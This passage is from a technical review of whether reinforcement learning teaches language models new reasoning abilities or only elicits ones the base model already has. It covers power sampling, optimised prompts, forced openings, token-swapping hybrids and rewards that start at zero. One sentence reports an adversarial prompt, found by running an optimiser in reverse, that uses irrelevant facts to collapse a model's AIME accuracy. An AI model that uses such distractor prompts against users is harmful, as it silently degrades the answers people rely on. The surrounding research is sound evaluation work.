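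3. Replace the old text x with the new text x′ with probability min(1, [p₀(x′)^α · q(x | x′)] / [p₀(x)^α · q(x′ | x)]). Otherwise keep x.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then go on to the next block.

Here q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current text is x. The two q terms correct for the method proposing some texts more often than others, and Z cancels from the ratio. If proposals in both directions are equally likely, a new text half as probable as the old one replaces it one time in 16 at α = 4. With enough repetitions, the samples would follow the power distribution exactly.

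Karan and Du tried several powers and found that 4 worked best, though accuracy changed little above 2. On MATH500, GRPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 49.6% to 78.5%. Without RL, the same model scored 69.0% with low-temperature sampling and 74.8% with power sampling. The recovery rate is therefore 19.4/28.9, or 67%, for low temperature and 25.2/28.9, or 87%, for power sampling. Because lowering the temperature was enough to recover two-thirds of the gain, studies that test the starting model only at its default temperature can greatly overstate what RL added.

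The results for Phi-3.5-mini-instruct look even better for power sampling, but they don't show that sampling can replace a good RL run, because the GRPO run was weak. GRPO raised the model's MATH500 score only from 40.0% to 40.6%, while power sampling reached 50.8%. The resulting recovery rate of 1,800% is meaningless because GRPO's gain was so small. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, power sampling beat the GRPO model by 59.8 points, but GRPO training on mathematics had lowered the model's score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

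Power sampling also takes much more compute than ordinary sampling. In Karan and Du's set-up, it generates almost nine times as many tokens. They note that answering a set of questions this way requires about as much generation as one pass of GRPO over the same set with eight rollouts per question.

Power sampling and RL reach similar accuracy on the first attempt, but RL narrows the range of answers much more. On MATH500, power sampling kept the base model's coverage at large k, while the GRPO model's pass@k levelled off.

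### Faster samplers and what drives the gains

*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) replaced the repeated rewriting with looking ahead. At each step, the method takes the eight most likely candidates, writes eight trial continuations from each, and uses the probabilities of these continuations to choose which candidate to keep. The time per MATH500 problem fell from 2.5 minutes to 0.22 minutes for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table gives MATH500 accuracy in per cent for the paper's three pairs of models, with the recovery rate in brackets.

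| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 49.8 | 36.2 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 (67%) | 62.8 (54%) | 36.6 (3%) |
| Most probable of 32 outputs | 68.4 (65%) | 65.0 (63%) | 42.0 (45%) |
| Power sampling, Metropolis–Hastings | 74.8 (87%) | 70.6 (86%) | 42.4 (48%) |
| Power sampling, look-ahead | 75.8 (91%) | 70.8 (87%) | 46.4 (78%) |
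| Majority vote among 16 outputs | 78.9 (101%) | 67.0 (71%) | 46.2 (77%) |
| GRPO model, one output | 78.5 | 74.0 | 49.2 |

How much of the RL gain sampling recovers depends on the model. Sampling at low temperature recovers two-thirds of the gain for one model and almost none for another. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, majority voting, which returns the most common final answer among 16 ordinary samples, matches GRPO's accuracy on these problems without any information about which answers are right.

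Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, kept the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm but changed where it rewrites. A random position usually falls in the middle of a calculation, so the new text repeats the old approach with small changes. Their method is more likely to choose positions where the model's uncertainty about the next token has just risen, such as where it chooses a proof strategy. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the method scored 79.0% on MATH500, compared with 73.1% for random positions in the same set-up. On the 2026 AIME problems, the same model scored 13.1% with the method and 4.8% with ordinary sampling, whereas Zhang and colleagues had found no consistent gain from power sampling on AIME.

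A baseline score can also depend heavily on the set-up. For ordinary sampling from Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, Zhou and colleagues measured 35.9%, while Karan and Du had measured 49.8%. A recovery rate could therefore be badly wrong if the three scores used to calculate it come from different papers.

These gains may not come from the power distribution itself. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) found that the samplers do not come close to that distribution with realistic amounts of computation. When a sampler rewrites a long stretch of text, the log-probabilities of the old and new versions often differ by tens of nats. A difference of 10 nats makes the ratio of the powered probabilities e²⁰ at α = 2 and e⁴⁰ at α = 4, so the sampler almost always keeps the more probable version, whatever the power. In practice, it moves towards more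 probable text and rarely goes back. Another sampler, which develops 64 partial outputs in parallel, ended with only six distinct beginnings among them.

Talwar and colleagues then tried a simple form of best-of-n that writes several outputs in parallel at low temperature, periodically keeps the partial outputs with the highest base-model probability, and copies them to replace the rest. This recovered most of the gains of the parallel sampler. Zhou and colleagues, however, found that their own method beat ordinary best-of-n with the same token budget in all six settings they tried, and low-temperature best-of-n in five of six. The two results are compatible because Zhou and colleagues selected among finished outputs, while Talwar and colleagues selected during writing, which keeps outputs that begin badly from using up the budget. The choice between these methods matters little for the question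 of elicitation, because they all select by the starting model's own probabilities and so add no information about which answers are correct.

Training can use the same signal. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) trains a model towards a frozen teacher's power distribution, with no reward for correct answers. It reports gains of up to 23.0 points on MATH500 over the untrained model at the same temperature. One output from the trained model recovered 94% of the gain that 16 candidates gave the untrained one. Talwar and colleagues also trained models towards the power distribution, and found that accuracy exceeded that of low-temperature sampling only for some models and tasks. Modest training did increase pass@k, however. This matters for tests that treat a higher pass@k as a sign of new ability, because the training only favoured what the base model already found probable.

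Sharpening can also make majority votes less accurate. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) compared votes among outputs from three models on three benchmarks, with and without power sampling at α = 4. Sharpening lowered the vote's accuracy in seven of the nine settings, by up to 18.5 points, even though it tended to make individual outputs correct more often. To see how both can happen, suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time. The right answer will usually win a large vote. If sharpening raises the right answer to 45% but puts the other 55% on a single wrong answer, each output is more likely to be correct, but a large vote will usually be wrong.

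Power sampling favors individual texts that are highly probable, so a right answer that the model can reach through many moderately probable lines of reasoning loses to a wrong answer with one very probable line. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) therefore adds up the probability of all the reasoning that leads to each final answer and sharpens those totals. Majority voting is the limiting case of this method. If power sampling fails to match an RL model, the starting model may still have the ability, spread over many different texts. An experimenter should also try voting before concluding that sampling can't match the RL model.

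### Agents that use tools

All these experiments concern models that answer in one go. Zhai and colleagues extended pass@k to agents that search in several rounds. Their metric, PASS@(k,T), limits each of the k attempts to T rounds of interaction. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions that require searching a small collection of paragraphs, and tested each model with 64 attempts per question and up to five rounds.

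On 100 "bridge" questions, where the second search depends on the result of the first, the RL model solved 81 and the starting model 77. The RL model solved five questions that the starting model did not, and failed one that the starting model solved. Its lead grew with k, the number of samples per question, whereas in mathematics the starting model overtook the RL model at large k. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the agent can do.

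The evidence is thin, because a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. The split was also five to one on 100 comparison questions, where the two searches are independent. Together, the two sets split ten to two, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time. But even on mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, there were three gains and three losses.

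A more basic problem is that RL did not improve first-attempt accuracy in this run. At k = 1, the RL model solved 33.5% of the bridge questions and the starting model solved 36.3%. Repeated sampling therefore had no first-attempt gain to match, and this run may not resemble those in which RL makes agents more accurate.

Zhai and colleagues attribute the expansion to reweighting, in which the RL model favours strategies that the starting model already had, especially ways of reasoning about the retrieved paragraphs. Reweighting can produce expansion because it can take a strategy from one success in 1,000 attempts to one in ten, which makes a success very likely within a budget of 64 attempts.

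*KARL* (2026), a report from Databricks' AI research group, describes a run with a much larger gain. The group trained GLM 4.5 Air, an open-weight model, to search document collections over many steps. One version learned to write biomedical reports, which a grader scores by how many of the expected facts they contain. Three rounds of RL raised its average score from 66.0 to 85.0. The highest-scoring of two attempts by the trained model beat the highest-scoring of sixteen by the starting model, and the group takes this as evidence that RL went beyond sharpening.

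Sixteen attempts are too few to show this. Suppose that RL raises the success rate on a problem from 5% to 40%. The starting model solves it within 16 attempts 56% of the time, and the trained model solves it within two attempts 64% of the time. The trained model scores higher even though the starting model could already solve the problem. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, too, many of the base models caught up only after more than 16 attempts. The score is also graded, so slightly more complete reports on every question would raise the best of 16 even if the trained model could answer no question that the starting model couldn't.

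A second KARL experiment used questions with a single correct answer. Before training, the group removed the prompts that the starting model had failed 16 times out of 16, so the model did not practise on them. After RL, the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts on 37.2% of these prompts. But 16 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 17%, at 95% confidence. If the true rate on a prompt were 3%, the starting model would fail all 16 attempts 61% of the time, and in a second set of 16 it would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. Sampling the starting model again might therefore have produced successes on a similar share of these prompts.

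Another KARL result suggests that some of the improvement came from better summaries. During long searches, the agent has to summarise its earlier steps to save space. When the starting model did the searching but the trained model wrote the summaries, accuracy rose from 44% to 54%, compared with 57% when the trained model did both. Better summaries alone accounted for ten of the 13 points. The starting model could already summarise, but this comparison does not show whether it could have written equally good summaries with more attempts.

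A simple control for the 37.2% figure would be to sample the starting model several hundred more times on the failed prompts alone. This would take much less compute than repeating the whole evaluation, and would show how many of those prompts the starting model could already solve.

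## Can a prompt or a few borrowed tokens reproduce the gain?

Changing a model's input often takes less computation than sampling its output repeatedly. A prompt does not alter the parameters, so if an instruction, a template or a few worked examples raise the starting model's score to the RL model's, the starting model probably already had the ability and RL only made it the default.

This inference can go wrong in two ways. A prompt can supply knowledge the model lacked, so the gain looks like elicitation but is not. A poor prompt can also hide an ability the starting model already has, so RL seems to install it. Yue and colleagues left worked examples out of their prompts, which kept outside knowledge out of the comparison but may have understated what the base models could do. The base models still caught up at large k, so better prompts would probably have strengthened that result.

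### Optimised prompts against RL

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared RL with *GEPA*, a program that writes prompts. GEPA starts from a short instruction and runs the model on a few training problems. A language model then reads the transcripts, the scores and any written feedback, such as compiler errors, and rewrites the instruction. If the new version scores better on those problems, it joins a pool of candidates. GEPA picks the next instruction to rewrite from the candidates with the best score on at least one validation problem, because always rewriting the one with the best overall score tends to stop producing improvements.

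Qwen3-8B averaged 45.2% on six tasks with the original prompts, 48.9% after GRPO with 24,000 rollouts, and 54.9% with GEPA's prompts, which took between about 1,800 and 7,100 rollouts per task. The recovery rate is 261%, mainly because GRPO gained so little. On HotpotQA, where the model has to search twice to answer a question, GRPO raised the score by one point and GEPA raised it by 20. GRPO's largest gain was on the 2025 AIME problems, from 27.3% to 38.0%. GEPA reached 32.0% on those problems, a recovery rate of 44%.

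The HotpotQA result also shows how a prompt can add knowledge. GEPA's prompt for another model, GPT-4.1 mini, describes in detail what to look for in the second search. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region. GEPA learned this advice from graded training problems, as RL might have done, and stored it in text instead of parameters. Prompts it developed with Qwen3-8B also raised GPT-4.1 mini's average from 53.0% to 62.0%. Knowledge about the tasks would explain this transfer, but so might clearer instructions, which could help any model. Either way, an optimised prompt that matches RL does not prove that the starting model could do the task unaided.

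### How much the template matters

A prompt can also make a model look much less able than it is. Agrawal and colleagues ran the prompt optimizer GEPA in reverse, to find an instruction that lowers accuracy without contradicting the task. Adding a few facts about honey, the Nile and dolphins to the prompt cut GPT-5 mini's accuracy on the 2025 AIME problems from 76% to 10%. The model ended most responses with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a number.

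Ordinary templates matter too, especially for base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, tested several base models on MATH500 with three prompts. One asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed final answer, another asks for a last line that starts with "Answer:", and the third shows four worked examples. The table gives accuracy on a single attempt, in per cent.

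| Base model | Boxed answer | "Answer:" line | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 35.2 | 42.2 | 38.8 |
| Olmo-3-32B | 46.0 | 69.8 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 54.9 | 43.6 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 72.2 | 55.3 | 52.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B-Base | 20.9 | 19.3 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | not tested | 0.5 | 18.7 |

No prompt is best for every model. Worked examples doubled SmolLM3's score and greatly improved the results of Llama, which had given no recognisable answer in 94% of its attempts without them. But the same examples lowered Qwen3-14B's score by 20 points compared with the boxed prompt.

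Models trained with RL also depend on the prompt template. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base with the boxed prompt, which raised its score on that prompt from 72% to 87%. With the "Answer:" prompt, the same RL model scored 58%, three points above the base model. An experimenter who tested the RL model with the boxed prompt and the base model with the "Answer:" prompt would report a gain of 31 points, about twice the gain on the boxed prompt alone. Testing both models on several prompts and comparing their best scores avoids this error and separates what the model learned about mathematics from what it learned about one template.

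### Two opening tokens

Wang and colleagues also found that an effective prompt can be as short as two tokens. They fixed the first two tokens of the base model's response and let the model write the rest. To choose these tokens, they took the model's 20 most likely openings, sampled 16 responses from each on 30 training problems, and kept the opening whose final answers agreed with each other most often. This search uses no answer key, so the opening can't contain information from the solutions.

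For Olmo-3-7B, the search chose a full stop, which completes the prompt's last sentence, then a blank line and "Okay". For Qwen3-14B-Base, it chose "Alright" and a comma. Each cell in the table gives single-attempt accuracy for the base model, the base model with the fixed opening, and the RL model trained directly from that base model.

| Benchmark | Olmo-3-7B | Recovery | Qwen3-14B-Base | Recovery |
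|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 42.2 / 77.9 / 75.0 | 109% | 72.2 / 86.6 / 86.8 | 99% |
| AMC23 | 30.9 / 59.5 / 66.2 | 81% | 46.1 / 72.1 / 71.4 | 103% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0 / 23.3 / 35.2 | 49% | 10.1 / 30.0 / 26.6 | 121% |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8 / 22.7 / 30.0 | 60% | 7.6 / 21.3 / 21.9 | 96% |

An arbitrary opening does not have this effect. Ten openings with random tokens gave Olmo between 27% and 47% on MATH500, compared with 42% with no fixed opening. Longer responses do not explain the gain, because some openings made responses about twice as long as "Okay" did and still lowered accuracy. Wang and colleagues also had GEPA write openings, with access to graded answers. The best of these scored 67.0% with Olmo and 79.3% with Qwen, well below the two-token openings. They ran GEPA only once per model, but the result suggests that an optimised prompt should not be treated as the upper limit of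 what a model can do.

"Okay" contains no mathematics, so its effect must come from what the model had learned to associate with it. The word opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in the data for Olmo's mid-training, a late stage of pretraining. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of this data and repeated the training. The retrained model solved 37.2% of MATH500 when its response had to begin with "Chicken", compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited sample. Instructions can work the same way. After a similar edit, "Think duck duck goose" (17%) was about as effective as "Think step by step" (15%).

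RL makes these openings more common. In Wang and colleagues' own GRPO runs, the probability of the chosen opening rose from 0.14 to 0.65 for Olmo-3-7B and from 0.04 to 0.58 for Qwen3-14B. To find out how much of the gain this explains, they let one Olmo model start each response, up to two tokens after the first blank line, and the other finish it:

| Who opens | Who continues | MATH500 accuracy |
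|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% |
| Base model | RL model | 43.7% |
| RL model | RL model | 75.1% |
| RL model | Base model | 77.7% |

On these problems, the opening of the response accounts for nearly all of the gain. The base model finishes a response as well as the RL model if it is given a good opening, and the RL model does little better than the base model after a bad one. This is some of the clearest published evidence for elicitation.

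Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, and their openings added only two or three points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already writes out solutions unprompted. For Olmo, the recovery rate falls from 109% on MATH500 to between 49% and 60% on the AIME problems. Qwen3-14B shows no such decline, possibly because its RL run was too weak to add much on hard problems. Wang and colleagues trained their Qwen models for 300 steps on the 7,500 MATH training problems. Their RL version of the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base scored 14.8% on AIME 2024 and 11.2% on AIME 2025. Zhang and colleagues trained the same base model for longer on harder problems and reached about 23% on both, even with a much lower limit on response length.

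### Several interventions on one model

The most complete set of comparisons so far uses that stronger RL model. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on about 17,000 competition problems, after removing duplicates of their test problems from 2022 and 2023. They tested it on all 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts per problem and at most 8,192 tokens per attempt. RL raised single-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Each row of the table shows a different way of changing the base model's output without training.

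| Intervention | pass@1 | Recovery | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0% | 30.0% |
| Begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% | 35.0% |
| "Alright", then the base model's top token where the models disagree | 14.7% | 51% | 36.7% |
| The RL model's top token where the models disagree | 18.4% | 90.5% | 43.3% |
| Insert "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.5% | −59% | 20.8% |
| Insert "Wait" and "Re" by fixed rules | 2.3% | −83% | 8.3% |
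| Make "Re" more probable | 8.5% | −16% | 24.2% |
| RL model | 19.3% | 100% | 40.0% |

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, power sampling had no consistent benefit on AIME. On MATH500, it recovered 18% of the RL gain for Qwen3-4B, 19% for Qwen3-8B and 27% for Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 87% in Karan and Du's main experiment. Part of the difference arises because Zhang and colleagues used the base model sampled at temperature 0.6 as their baseline, while Karan and Du used ordinary sampling. Karan and Du's figure would be 61% if measured from their own low-temperature score. The remaining difference may come from the models or from the strength of the RL runs.

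Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the RL model does, recovered 35% of the gain, but this figure is imprecise. Forcing "Alright, I", which is also how the RL model usually begins, recovered only 17%, and the base model's accuracy varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% across runs. Some of the effect may also come from compensating for a poor prompt template. All the models received a chat format, and in 43% of cases "Alright" replaced the word "Assistant", which suggests that the base model was continuing the format instead of answering the question.

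Most of the gain came from later tokens. The hybrid that recovered 90.5% of the gain (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%) ran both models on the same text at every step. If their most likely next tokens differed, it used the RL model's token; otherwise it sampled from the base model. The RL model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, roughly 250 per response. On MATH500, the same method recovered 107%, 89% and 86% of the gain for the three pairs of models.

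All 1,920 hybrid responses on AIME began with "Alright", so comparing them with the forced-opening responses isolates the effect of the later choices. Those choices added 5.2 points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.6), more than half of the RL gain. Some of this could have come from taking a model's top token at uncertain points instead of sampling. To check, Zhang and colleagues kept the opening and the positions but used the base model's top token, which added only 1.5 points, so the other 3.7 came from the RL model's choices.

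### What the borrowed tokens do

One AIME problem is to count the pairs of integers (x, y) between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The equation factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y) = 0, which gives one family of 67 pairs and another of 51. The pair (0, 0) is in both, so the answer is 117. The base model failed all 16 times, and two of its responses gave 118. In one hybrid response, the text had just reached 118 when the base model's next choice was a new section heading and the RL model's was "Wait". The response then checked for overlap, mostly in the base model's words, and reached the right answer.

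The base model could evidently check for overlap but did not do so unprompted, so RL may teach a model when to use reasoning it already has. Zhang and colleagues tried to prompt the same checks with simple rules for inserting "Wait". When they inserted it wherever the base model started a section heading right after a formula, accuracy fell by more than half. Another rule inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens. All 282 responses with six or more of these insertions were wrong, although the RL model uses the word about as often.

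Words like "Wait" are also a small part of what the RL model contributes. Zhang and colleagues examined the 38 correct hybrid responses to problems that the base model had failed all 16 times. Of the 9,099 borrowed tokens that changed the text, about 75% were ordinary words, often paraphrases. Only 2% were openings and pauses such as "Alright" and "Wait", and another 2% were numbers. In a problem about a game where players may remove one or four pieces, for example, the base model wrote 2 where the RL model wrote 4. That substitution looks more like correcting a mistake than deciding when to reflect.

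Questioning the right step doesn't always lead to a correct answer. On a problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola, the hybrid's response placed the diagonals along the axes. A borrowed "Wait" then led to a question about whether they had to lie there. They don't, but the response kept the assumption and gave 959 instead of 480. The RL model also failed this problem on all 16 attempts.

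The failed rules show only that these particular triggers do not work. The base model may still have the information to choose well. Zhang and colleagues found that the base model's uncertainty predicts very accurately where RL changed the next-token probabilities most, so finding the right positions is fairly easy and the hard part is choosing the token. They did not test a learned rule for choosing it.

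### Swapping tokens in both directions

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, swapped tokens in both directions between Qwen2.5-32B and two RL models trained from it. One was trained with SimpleRL, a fairly conservative GRPO recipe, and the other with DAPO, which has no KL penalty and lets rare tokens gain probability faster. In the forward direction, the base model writes the response, but the RL model supplies the next token wherever the two models' next-token distributions differ by more than a threshold. In the reverse direction, the RL model writes and the base model supplies those tokens. The table shows how many tokens per response, on average, had to be changed to match the other model's accuracy, and what share of the response they made up.

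| RL model and test | Base accuracy | RL accuracy | Forward: tokens to reach RL level | Reverse: tokens to fall to base level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | 8.2% | 25.5% | 38 (3.9%) | 29 (5.0%) |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | 5.3% | 12.7% | 13 (1.5%) | 31 (4.7%) |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | 8.2% | 44.8% | 280 (7.8%) | 173 (10.1%) |
| DAPO, AIME 2025 | 5.0% | 32.0% | 230 (6.5%) | 181 (9.9%) |

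Meng and colleagues also limited the number of swaps, and the main model finished the response alone once it reached the limit. As they raised the limit, accuracy rose gradually in the forward direction and fell gradually in the reverse direction. The gain on these problems is therefore spread over many choices, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, rather than concentrated in the opening, as it was for Olmo on MATH500.

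The reverse result is weaker evidence than it looks because careless changes can damage any solution. Inserting the RL model's own second-choice tokens at the same positions would show how much of the drop comes from disruption alone.

### How much a few tokens can carry

A high recovery rate from swapping is partly built into the method. If Zhang and colleagues' hybrid took the base model's top token wherever the models agree, instead of sampling, it would write exactly what the RL model writes when always choosing its own top token, whatever RL had taught that model. Meng and colleagues prove a related bound. If the RL model supplies the token wherever the KL divergence between the next-token distributions exceeds ε, the divergence between whole responses from the hybrid and from the RL model is at most ε times the average number of unswapped tokens, or 1 nat for ε = 0.001 and 1,000 unswapped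 tokens. The recovery rate therefore can't distinguish elicitation from installation, and the informative result is how few tokens have to change.

Even a few tokens can carry a lot of information. A choice between two equally plausible words carries one bit, so 250 such choices carry 250 bits. An AIME answer takes fewer than 10 bits, because there are only 1,000 possibilities. In principle, a model that had the answer could steer another model to it with a handful of words, even if the other model could never have solved the problem. Each borrowed token also becomes part of the text that the base model continues. The base model wrote 96% of the tokens in Zhang and colleagues' hybrid responses, but those responses averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly as long as the RL model's and almost twice as long as the base model's own.

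Most of the borrowed tokens were already plausible to the base model, which strengthens the case for elicitation. At positions where the distributions differed substantially, the RL model's top choice was among the base model's top three more than 90% of the time for SimpleRL and more than 80% for DAPO. Supervised fine-tuning on written solutions changed far more positions in the same base model, so not all training changes only a few.

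The exceptions are more common in the stronger RL model. At these positions, the base model gave a probability below 1% to about 5% of the DAPO model's top choices, but to almost none of SimpleRL's. If the same share applied to the 280 tokens in the table, a typical response would contain about 14 such tokens. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that these rare tokens may matter for the gain. One test would be to let the hybrid borrow only tokens with a probability of at least 1% under the base model. If accuracy stayed at the RL level, the gain would come from choosing among tokens that were already plausible under the base model, although the base model might still almost never make the whole series of choices by itself.

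### Many attempts with the hybrid

Zhang and colleagues also compared coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in a given number of attempts. They used up to 512 attempts per problem for the base and RL models and up to 256 for the hybrid. With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the AIME problems and the RL model 61.4%, so RL had not extended coverage, as in most of Yue and colleagues' experiments. The hybrid, which chose between the two models token by token, solved 67.5%. Choosing once per response instead gave 61.5%, about the same as either model alone. Results for Qwen3-8B were similar, with 68.3% for the base model, 66.8% for the RL model and 72.5% for the hybrid.

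One explanation is that the RL model's choices are useful on more problems than its coverage suggests, because RL also lowered that coverage by making its responses less varied. The hybrid uses those choices but keeps more of the base model's variety. In 16 attempts, the base model produced 15.6 different openings on average, the hybrid 9.7 and the RL model 3.2.

It is less certain whether the hybrid solves problems the base model can't. Its lead over the RL model has a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 11.0 points, but the interval for its lead over the base model is −0.3 to 10.7, which includes zero. Zhang and colleagues graded only the final answers, so some successes at k = 256 may be lucky guesses. The hybrid also runs both models for every token, so the base model could make about twice as many attempts of the same length with the same computation.

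## Can RL teach a task that the starting model never solves?

If the starting model already solves a task occasionally, a higher score after RL may only mean that it succeeds more often. A task the model never solves seems to remove this ambiguity, because there are no earlier successes to make more frequent. Any score above zero after training would mean that RL installed something new.

Ordinary RL stalls on tasks that the starting model never solves, because GRPO provides no training signal when every rollout in a group fails. Experimenters therefore have to add something to get training started, such as partial credit, easier problems or part of a solution. Any of these additions makes a later success harder to interpret.

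### An invented programming language

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, report success in using RL to teach a task that the starting model never solved. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a tape of coloured symbols. A factory has two kinds of parts: pullers, which remove the front symbol and route the robot according to that symbol's colour, and painters, which add a symbol to the end of the tape.

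Sun and colleagues replaced the game's pictures with a text language they invented and wrote new puzzles for it. The language is unlikely to appear in any model's pretraining data, because it is new and the original game's solutions were available only as images on old websites. The prompt explains the whole language and shows one short example.

In the main experiment, the model had to write a factory that accepts a robot only if the robot's tape contains a given sequence, such as blue-red-red-red. The experiment used 742 training problems and 100 test problems, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all its test cases. The starting model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts at each.

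Each training step used 16 rollouts on each of 48 problems, 768 in total. GRPO made no progress with the strict reward, which was 1 for a fully correct program and 0 otherwise. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit equal to the share of test cases a program passed. This reward rose at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs fully correct.

Training succeeded when it began with partial credit and then switched to the strict reward. For about 450 steps after the switch, the success rate stayed below 1%. It then jumped, and the trained model eventually solved essentially all the test problems. A different model, Nemotron-14B, made a similar jump when trained on the same puzzles. The method failed on a harder family of puzzles, in which the factory has to put symbols at the front of the tape. The partial-credit score rose a little, but the model never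 wrote a fully correct program.

Sun and colleagues studied transfer with a different task, writing programs that simulate balls bouncing inside polygons. The starting model could already solve some of the basic problems, so these results do not show how far an ability learned from zero would transfer. After 300 steps with the strict reward, the model solved 70–85% of new problems at the training difficulty. On progressively harder versions, the rate fell to 50–75%, then to 15–50%, and finally to single digits. The model solved 60–70% of problems that combined two features it had practised separately, such as a moving container and gravity, compared with almost none before RL. It still solved almost none of the scenes constructed so that a ball follows a perfectly periodic path. A fully correct simulator should handle those scenes too, so the model had probably learned to write programs that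 work only for typical scenes.

### What a zero proves

After 128 failures on one problem, the model's success rate on it could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence, because 1 − 0.05^(1/128) is 0.023. Pooling the 12,800 failures on all 100 test problems gives a tighter limit on the average rate, about 0.023%, or one in 4,300. The rate on a single problem could still be much higher, since a model that solved one problem 2.3% of the time and never solved the other 99 would also average 0.023%.

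Training draws far more samples than the evaluation does. DELTA's strict phase drew about 346,000 rollouts in 450 steps. If only one in 10,000 had been correct throughout that phase, the run would still have contained about 35 successes. A single success in a group of 16 has an advantage of about 3.9, so each one strongly reinforces that response. A model can therefore score zero in the evaluation and still succeed often enough in training to learn from the strict reward.

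The failed GRPO run provides stronger evidence about the starting model's success rate than the evaluation does. Sun and colleagues used no KL penalty, so the parameters received no gradient as long as every reward was zero, and each rollout was another sample from the starting model. A hundred steps without a success would limit the average success rate on the training problems to about one in 26,000. If an experimenter drew as many samples from the starting model as the strict phase used and none succeeded, the limit would fall to one in 115,000. That result would support a claim that RL installed something new much more strongly than pass@128 does.

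*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) studied how many successes RL needs, using small models trained from scratch on text puzzles. A key usually opens a chest, but after the key has failed a few times, the model should switch to another tool. The experimenters controlled how often the pretraining puzzles showed this switch, and so how often the model tried it before RL.

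The best predictor of whether GRPO would teach the model to switch was the expected number of groups in which at least one rollout switched and won. With about 10 such groups over the whole run, one run in ten learned to switch; with 35, half did; and with 80, nine in ten did. The number of groups matters more than the number of successes because a second success in the same group adds little. With the same total number of rollouts, 9 of 10 runs succeeded with groups of 4, but only 1 of 10 with groups of 256.

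When the switch appeared in at most 1 of 232 decisions in the pretraining games, none of 90 runs learned it. RL made the switch rarer because it kept rewarding the key. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then repeated the 1-in-232 condition with four and eight times as much training, and 15 of 20 runs learned the switch. The original amount of training alone would have suggested that RL could not teach it. The threshold of 35 groups applies only to these models and puzzles, and its match with the 35 successes in the DELTA calculation is a coincidence.

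A shortage of successes also limits RL on practical tasks. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. The training was stable, but by step 146 only about 5% of rollouts passed any test, the average reward was flat, and the model had gained no new ability to fix bugs. We would expect this result if the run produced too few successes, so it does not show that RL could never teach the task.

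### Why a sudden jump is weak evidence

Sun and colleagues call the jump "grokking", a term for when a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to generalise. They present it as evidence that RL discovered a new strategy, but RL can produce the same jump by steadily reinforcing a rare behaviour the model already had.

Suppose that the success rate s is small, and that each sampled success raises log s by about the same amount. The number of successes per step is proportional to s, so

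d(log s)/dt = c · s

for some constant c. If the rate starts at s₀, the solution is

s(t) = s₀ / (1 − t/T), where T = 1/(c · s₀)

With s₀ = 0.01% and T = 450 steps, the success rate is only 0.1% at step 405. It reaches 1% around step 446 and then rises steeply, although the formula no longer holds once s is large. Plotted on a linear scale, this would look like a long failure followed by a sudden discovery, even though the model was improving all along. A logarithmic scale would help to distinguish steady improvement from sudden discovery, if each point uses enough rollouts to measure a very low rate.

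The formula also implies that a starting rate ten times lower makes the flat phase ten times longer. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, discussed below, stopped its runs after 1,000 steps or 24 hours, and limits like these can end a run before a jump occurs.

Mixed training sets can also produce flat phases when they contain large jumps in difficulty. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses a simplified model of RL on problems of different lengths. If the next length is much harder than those the learner has mastered, reward on that length stays near zero for a long time and then rises abruptly. In this account, the abrupt rise comes from extending a skill the learner had already begun to develop on earlier problems.

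### Easier problems and partial solutions

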